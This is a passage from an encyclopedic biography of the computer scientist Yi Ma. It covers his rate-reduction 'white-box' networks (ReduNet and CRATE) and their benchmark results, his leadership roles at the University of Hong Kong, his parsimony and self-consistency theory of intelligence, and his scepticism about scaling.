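The second row of the table shows how this works. Let both vectors in the first class be (1, 0) and both in the second be (0.6, 0.8). Before rescaling, the update with η = 1 moves the first pair to (1.102, −0.127) and the second to (0.559, 0.957). The angle between the classes grows from 53 to 66 degrees, and ΔR rises from 0.207 to 0.257. Each further layer recalculates E and Cⱼ from the new vectors. The second layer widens the angle to 75 degrees, and the third widens it to 81.

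A new input has no label, so the network estimates its class at every layer by comparing the lengths of the vectors Cⱼz, which are short when z fits class j. For the vector (0.6, 0.8) in the example, the lengths are 1.62 for the first class and 0.4 for the second. A softmax function, which converts a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one, then gives most of the weight to the second class. This step makes the layer non-linear.

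Like layers in successful networks, the finished layer adds a correction to its input, as a residual network does, and has a parallel branch for each class. Convolutions, which apply the same small filter all over an image, also follow from the objective if the classification must not depend on where an object appears. The training data then include every shifted copy of each image, and E and Cⱼ become matrices that carry out convolutions.

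The calculation also sets ReduNet's parameters directly from the training data, layer by layer, so it doesn't need backpropagation, which ordinary networks use to adjust every layer by working backwards from errors in the output. But ReduNet has to invert large matrices, and its layers depend on having representative data for every class. Chan and his co-authors demonstrated it on small problems such as handwritten digits and did not try to match the best trained networks. ReduNet's resemblance to residual networks is suggestive, but many other objectives would also give layers that add a correction to their input, since any gradient step does this.

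### CRATE

By 2023 the transformer had become the dominant design for both language and images. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. Each layer has an attention step, which combines information across tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. Yu, Sam Buchanan and colleagues (2023) derived a similar design, called CRATE, in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*.

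They changed the objective in two ways. The columns of Z became the tokens of an image, and a set of learned subspaces, with bases U₁ to U_K, replaced the labelled classes. They also added a penalty on the number of non-zero entries, to make the tokens sparse:

maximise R(Z) − Rc(Z; U₁, …, U_K) − λ‖Z‖₀.

Each layer improves this objective in two stages, starting with a step that reduces Rc. As in ReduNet, computing this step exactly requires inverting a matrix. Yu and his co-authors approximated the inverse with the first terms of a series, which contain the inner products between tokens after projection onto each subspace. They then applied a softmax to those inner products. This produces a form of attention in which each subspace corresponds to one "head", one of several attention calculations that run in parallel. An ordinary head uses two different matrices to compute the vectors it compares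 between tokens, and a third to compute the information passed between them. CRATE uses the single matrix U_k for all three purposes.

The second stage makes the tokens sparse, with a learned dictionary D:

z⁺ = ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(z − Dz) − ηλ).

ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. The formula is one step of a standard sparse coding algorithm and is closely related to the way robust principal component analysis shrinks entries. This formula takes the place of the small network in an ordinary transformer.

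A CRATE layer of a given width needs about a quarter as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as an ordinary one. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories of photographs, was nevertheless lower than that of ordinary vision transformers (ViT) of similar total size:

| Model | Parameters, millions | ImageNet accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7 |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2 |
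| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5 |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4 |

The largest CRATE model did slightly worse than a vision transformer with less than a thirteenth of its parameters. CRATE-Large was more than three times the size of CRATE-Base but scored only half a percentage point higher. The comparison also somewhat favours CRATE, because the ordinary transformers in it could have scored higher. Hugo Touvron and colleagues had reached 79.8 per cent in 2021 with a transformer the size of ViT-Small and a better training procedure. The leading models of 2022 scored about 91 per cent.

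### How much the derivation explains

CRATE gives a reason for several features of a transformer that otherwise look like unrelated engineering choices. Attention compresses the tokens towards a set of subspaces, each head handles a different subspace, and the second half of each layer makes the result sparse. Yu and his co-authors found that in trained models, Rc and the number of non-zero entries mostly fell from layer to layer, even though the models had been trained only to predict the correct labels.

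The derivation does not specify the subspaces and dictionaries. CRATE learns them by backpropagation, with a different set for each layer, so it loses ReduNet's most distinctive property. One can also know that a head projects onto a subspace without knowing what that subspace represents in a picture.

The attention step also has a problem. The series for the inverse begins with a term that shrinks the tokens, followed by one that expands them, and CRATE's attention keeps the second but omits the first. In *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024), Yunzhe Hu, Difan Zou and Dong Xu showed that the step can therefore increase Rc, the quantity it is meant to reduce. But they found that the full objective predicted the performance of CRATE variants on new images better than several standard measures did. So the objective may be useful even if CRATE's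 layers do not optimise it in the way the derivation describes.

Later work improved the accuracy but followed the derivation somewhat less closely. In *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, Jinrui Yang and colleagues (2024) enlarged the dictionary, used a second dictionary to convert the sparse code back into a token, and added a connection that carries the input past the sparse coding step. Their largest reported gain, which also involved more training data, brought accuracy to 85.1 per cent, close to that of large ordinary transformers. But these changes make the second half of the layer look much more like the small network it was supposed to replace, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the theory and how much to restoring parts of the standard design.

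Three papers from 2025 used the theory to simplify existing designs. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the work. In *Token Statistics Transformer*, Ziyang Wu, Tianjiao Ding and colleagues (2025) rewrote the coding rate so that a layer needs only summary statistics of the tokens, and doubling the tokens only doubles the work. Their model with 68 million parameters reached 80.3 per cent on ImageNet, against 81.8 per cent for an ordinary transformer with 87 million. In *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, Peng Wang and colleagues (2025) left out the second half of the layer, and their model came close to the performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

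The most practical of the three applies the coding rate to an ordinary transformer. DINO, a method from Facebook's researchers, trains a network without labels to give similar features to different crops of the same picture. A network could do this by giving every picture the same features, and DINO needs several delicate adjustments to prevent that. In *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization*, Wu, Jingyuan Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed most of these adjustments and added R(Z), which directly rewards features that spread out, to the objective. With a mid-sized transformer, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 72.9 to 74.9 per cent when they classified each picture by its nearest neighbours. This is good evidence that the coding rate is useful in training, although it does not help explain the transformer itself.

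All of these models have fewer than a billion parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. The derivation does not yet explain the abilities that appear in larger models, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

### The 2022 textbook and three fellowships

Wright and Ma collected the older theory in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis with Low-Dimensional Models* (Cambridge University Press, 2022). The first part explains when sparse and low-rank structure can be recovered from incomplete or damaged data, the second covers the algorithms, and the third covers applications, including magnetic resonance imaging, face recognition and the recovery of shape from shading. The last chapter derives deep networks from rate reduction, so the book presents them as a continuation of the sparse and low-rank methods. One University of Hong Kong profile mistakenly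 lists Ma's 2016 book with Vidal and Sastry, *Generalized Principal Component Analysis*, under the same title.

By then, three professional societies had elected Ma a fellow, all for work that came before the white-box networks or had little to do with them. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers elected him in 2013 for "contributions to computer vision and pattern recognition". The Association for Computing Machinery followed in 2017, citing the "theory and application of low-dimensional models" in the same two fields. The Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics elected him in 2020 for his work on low-dimensional models, covering both the mathematics and the algorithms, and for applying them to images and vision.

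## Leading data science and computing at the University of Hong Kong since 2023

In November 2022 Ma announced that he would leave California to direct a data science institute at the University of Hong Kong. Pandaily's *UC Berkeley Professor Yi Ma to Leave US for University of Hong Kong* called the move the start of his new "five-year plan". According to the University of Hong Kong's *Staff news* (2023), he became director on 12 January 2023 for a term running to the end of 2027.

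Ma succeeded T. W. Lam as head of the University of Hong Kong's computer science department on 1 June 2023, according to the university's *Professor Yi MA Assumes Headship of Computer Science Department*. He led the department until July 2024, when it became part of a new School of Computing and Data Science led by Ma.

| Post | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Director, Musketeers Foundation Institute of Data Science | 12 January 2023 | Term runs to 31 December 2027 |
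| Head, Department of Computer Science | 1 June 2023 | July 2024 |
| Director, School of Computing and Data Science | 1 July 2024 | Current |

He still holds both directorships. His University of Hong Kong profile, *Professor Ma, Yi*, lists them alongside a chair in artificial intelligence, and the university's *Governance* page listed him as the institute's director in November 2026.

Ma's title is Director, and he signs his *Director's Message* that way. People sometimes call him the school's dean, perhaps because he was an executive dean at ShanghaiTech. The institute's first director was Max Shen, a vice-president of the university, who already had the job when the institute opened in January 2022. The university lists Shen as the founding director, although Ma's own biography calls Ma "inaugural".

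Sources conflict on his position at Berkeley. The University of Hong Kong still describes him as a Berkeley professor, and one of its profiles lists him as on leave from Berkeley since January 2023. But Ma said in October 2024 that he had given up his Berkeley tenure to work in Hong Kong, according to the South China Morning Post's *The scientist on a mission to nurture AI talent in Hong Kong* (2024), an interview reposted on a blog. He had first moved to Hong Kong on a two-year sabbatical.

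The university's description is probably out of date, since the latest event on the profile that mentions his leave took place in November 2024. In December 2025, the host of the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *The Mathematical Foundations of Intelligence* (2025) introduced Ma as a visiting professor at Berkeley and a former full professor there. He most likely went on leave in 2023, resigned his tenured post by October 2024 and has had only a visiting title since.

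### Why he moved

Ma said in *HKU's New Head of Data Science* (University of Hong Kong, 2023) that the university's senior management had approached him. He expected Hong Kong to need a great many trained people as it built a high-tech industry. He also thought that no leading university, including Berkeley and Stanford, had yet worked out how to teach data science, so a good curriculum in Hong Kong could influence the others.

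By 2024 he was talking more about China as a whole, telling the South China Morning Post that the country had plenty of talent but lacked "a mechanism to nurture them". He wanted to recreate the environment he had known at Microsoft Research Asia, where his colleagues had included Tang Xiaoou, later a co-founder of the AI company SenseTime, and Wang Jian, later Alibaba's chief technology officer. He also valued Hong Kong's academic independence. Political tension was starting to affect AI research, and he felt he was a little more useful in Hong Kong than at Berkeley because scientists needed to keep talking to each other.

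### The institute and the school

The institute began with a gift of HK$150 million (about US$19 million) from the Musketeers Education and Culture Charitable Foundation. The University of Hong Kong's *HKU launches Institute of Data Science with HK$150 million donation* (2022) set out three research areas: the basic methods of data science, AI whose decisions people can understand, and the use of data to run cities and societies. Those plans predate Ma's arrival, but the second area suited his years of work on white-box networks.

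Ma's first priority was a postgraduate research programme on the theory and computation behind machine intelligence. He also wanted to hire people who could apply data science in other fields. He pointed out that data scientists don't produce the data, so they have to work with the physicists and doctors who do. The institute's steering committee includes professors of finance, medicine, philosophy and law.

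He also planned to recruit experts on privacy, security and ethics. In the same 2023 interview he said he was "not worried about machines right now", because they do what they are designed to do, and that he was more concerned about the people who might manipulate them. Many AI safety researchers would dispute the premise, since training can give a network behaviour that nobody designed.

The university formed the school by merging the Department of Computer Science, from the Faculty of Engineering, with the Department of Statistics and Actuarial Science, from the Faculty of Science, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Introduction* to the school. It later added a department of AI and data science. Ma told the South China Morning Post that there was a "compelling intellectual reason" for the merger, namely that education had to catch up with AI. The university's president backed the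 merger, and the departments supported it unanimously. The provost, Richard Wong, linked it to plans to make Hong Kong an international centre for education and research in computing.

The University of Hong Kong says the school has about 60 scientists, 800 postgraduate students and 15 academic programmes, and admits 1,200 students a year. The school's first undergraduates arrived in August 2025. It also offers an elective called "Artificial Intelligence Literacy I" to undergraduates in every subject.

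The school has a second site in Zhangjiang Science City, a technology district in Shanghai. It began its first "dual-site" semester there in January 2026, and more than 1,300 people came to the site's first open day in March.

The university presents the literacy course and the Shanghai site as the school's projects and does not credit Ma personally. He did say on the podcast that moving to Hong Kong had let him redesign courses around recent progress in AI, including a new one on deep networks that he taught in autumn 2025. Emmanuel Candès, who worked with Ma on robust principal component analysis and won the Shaw Prize in 2026, sits on the school's advisory board.

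### The Conference on Parsimony and Learning

Ma co-founded an annual conference for researchers who study what Stanford Data Science calls "parsimonious, low-dimensional structures" in machine learning, signal processing and optimisation. Most of his work since Illinois falls within this subject. The first meeting took place in Hong Kong in January 2024, with Ma as general chair and his institute as local host. Stanford hosted the second in March 2025.

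The third conference was in Tübingen, Germany, in March 2026. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *CPAL Conference on Parsimony and Learning 2026 in Tübingen* (2026) reports that the talks covered the scaling, safety and efficiency of large language models as well as theory. Ma was general chair again, and his institute was one of the sponsors, along with a German security research centre and Michigan State University. In the University of Hong Kong's *CPAL 2026* (2026), Yingyu Liang, a professor at Ma's institute, says the meeting's small size helped senior and junior researchers discuss basic questions together.

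### Parsimony and self-consistency

Parsimony is also one of the two principles in a theory of intelligence that Ma has promoted since 2022. He set out the theory that year in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, a position paper he wrote with the neuroscientist Doris Tsao and the computer scientist Harry Shum. Shum is on the institute's advisory committee.

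Under the principle of parsimony, which concerns what to learn, an intelligent system should find whatever is predictable in its observations and store it as simply as possible. Ma makes this precise with coding rate reduction, the objective behind his white-box networks.

On Machine Learning Street Talk, Ma used eight points on a line to explain the difficulty. They could be eight separate facts, samples from the whole line, or samples from a plane that contains it. Comparing volumes doesn't help, because the points, the line and the plane all have zero volume in a higher-dimensional space. Ma's solution is to tolerate a small error ε, which in effect turns each point into a ball of radius ε.

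If eight points lie at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, the balls of radius ε around them stay apart when ε = 0.4 but join into a single strip when ε = 0.6. At some such stage, a line takes less information to store than eight points. If four of the points are at 0 to 3 and the other four at 10 to 13, ε = 0.6 gives two strips, which do not meet until ε reaches 3.5. The simplest description therefore depends on how much error one accepts and how many samples one has. Ma said that he and his students were still working out the different roles of ε.

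Self-consistency concerns how to learn. A system should check its memory by using it to recreate what it has observed. It encodes an observation x as a memory z, decodes z into a prediction x̂, and encodes the prediction again:

x → z → x̂ → ẑ.

It then compares z with ẑ. Both are inside the system, so it never has to measure its error in the outside world. Ma's example is that people know a picture frame is rectangular without measuring it. He traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in the 1940s founded cybernetics, the study of feedback in animals and machines.

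An internal check can miss mistakes, though. Suppose every real point lies on the line y = 2x, but the encoder registers only x and the memory stores the line as y = x. The point (1, 2) comes back as (1, 1), and the encoder registers 1 both times. Registering y as well would reveal the mistake, because y changes from 2 to 1. In the method Ma and his students developed, the encoder and decoder therefore train against each other, with the encoder learning to expose differences and the decoder learning to remove them.

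Ma said his group had proved that this works when the data lie in several subspaces of low enough dimension for the encoder to tell errors apart. He believes it also works for more general data but has no proof. Kevin Murphy, a machine learning researcher who had reviewed Ma's latest book, objected through the podcast's host that rate reduction also needs a limit on errors in reconstructing the original data. Ma largely agreed. The tolerance ε affects those errors but does not limit them, and he recommended checking against the original data wherever possible. The closed loop has not yet been proven as a substitute for ordinary training and remains mainly a hypothesis about how animals learn.

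### An open textbook

That book is *Learning Deep Representations of Data Distributions*, which Ma wrote with Sam Buchanan, Druv Pai and Peng Wang and released online on 18 August 2025. It is free to read. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Prof. Yi Ma Featured on Machine Learning Street Talk* (2025), the authors keep the source and revision history on the code-sharing site GitHub, where readers can contribute.

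The book argues that methods as different as principal component analysis and the transformer are all ways of finding low-dimensional structure in data, under different constraints. It extends the argument to diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Each step moves a point closer to where real data lie, so Ma regards removing noise as a form of compression. Citing the saying that all roads lead to Rome, he compares adding noise to data to building the roads outwards, and removing it to following them back.

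Ma also uses compression to explain why very large networks often do well on new data even when they have enough adjustable numbers to memorise their training examples. He argues that if every layer pulls points towards a line, the points end up on the line whether the surrounding space has two dimensions or a million. He was confident enough of this to tell his students to stop writing papers on overfitting, the failure in which a network memorises its examples without learning the pattern.

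But the argument depends on the layers pulling towards the right structure. With too few examples, they could pull towards the examples instead. The second version of the book, which came about six months after the first, addresses this problem. *Preface to Version 2.0* describes a new section on when removing noise leads to generalisation and when to memorisation. The authors also split a long chapter in two to cover noise removal and lossy coding separately, and drew on their experience of teaching the Hong Kong course. They retitled the book *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, with the alternative title *A Mathematical Theory of Memory*.

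### Knowledge, intelligence and scaling

The word "memory" reflects a distinction Ma often makes. He describes four stages in which life has accumulated knowledge: evolution stores it in DNA, individual animals store it in their brains, societies pass it on through language, and science uses abstract reasoning to go beyond observation. For example, nobody has followed two parallel lines to infinity, yet geometry begins from assumptions about them. Ma says his theory covers the kind of memory that animals and humans share, and that nobody yet knows what made the last stage possible.

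He thinks large language models work at the level of memory too. Human language is already a compressed record of what people have learned through their senses, and a language model compresses that record again with methods suited to raw data. Ma doubts that the result amounts to understanding, but he called this an open question and said that the difference between memorising and understanding still needed a formal definition, as computability did before Alan Turing.

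Ma believes that stored knowledge is always limited, however much a system has, and that the general part of intelligence is the ability to notice errors and revise what one knows. This is why he told the South China Morning Post that training on ever more data and computing power was "against the nature of intelligence". He compared most chatbots to students who have memorised a great deal but are still not very smart. He also disagreed that AI would keep following "scaling laws", the observed pattern in which models improve steadily as developers add data and computing.

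His account of current systems has since become slightly more favorable. Ma promised to explain the "limitations of the current practice" in his abstract for *Pursuing the Nature of Intelligence*, an invited talk at a machine learning conference in April 2025. For a 2026 talk with the same title, he promised to discuss "both capabilities and limitations". He also described his goal more modestly, as true intelligence "at least at the level for a predictive and generative memory".

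Ma's prediction that scaling would soon stop producing major advances is hard to reconcile with results announced in July 2025, nine months after the newspaper interview. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an AI model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. These results do not isolate the effect of scale, because developers had improved their training methods as well as adding computing power. Other evidence fits Ma's doubts better. He said on the podcast that, about a year earlier, he and his colleagues had asked leading models simple questions about pictures, such as which object was to the left of another. Most did worse than random guessing, and only Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT did slightly better. Those models date from about 2024, so the test is weak evidence about current ones.

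Benchmark scores cannot show whether a model is intelligent by Ma's definition, which requires it to revise its own memory in response to errors. Proving a famous theorem shows what a model can do with its knowledge, but not that it can keep learning from experience. The olympiad results do challenge Ma's narrower claim that logical deduction belongs to the scientific stage, beyond the empirical memory he attributes to language models, because olympiad problems call for rigorous proofs. He has suggested that models may only be imitating how people solve such problems, but settling this would require a formal test of understanding, which he says nobody has yet devised.

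Ma's own alternative also needs testing at scale. He said on Machine Learning Street Talk that his group could try its designs on only a couple of hundred graphics cards, far fewer than large AI companies use.
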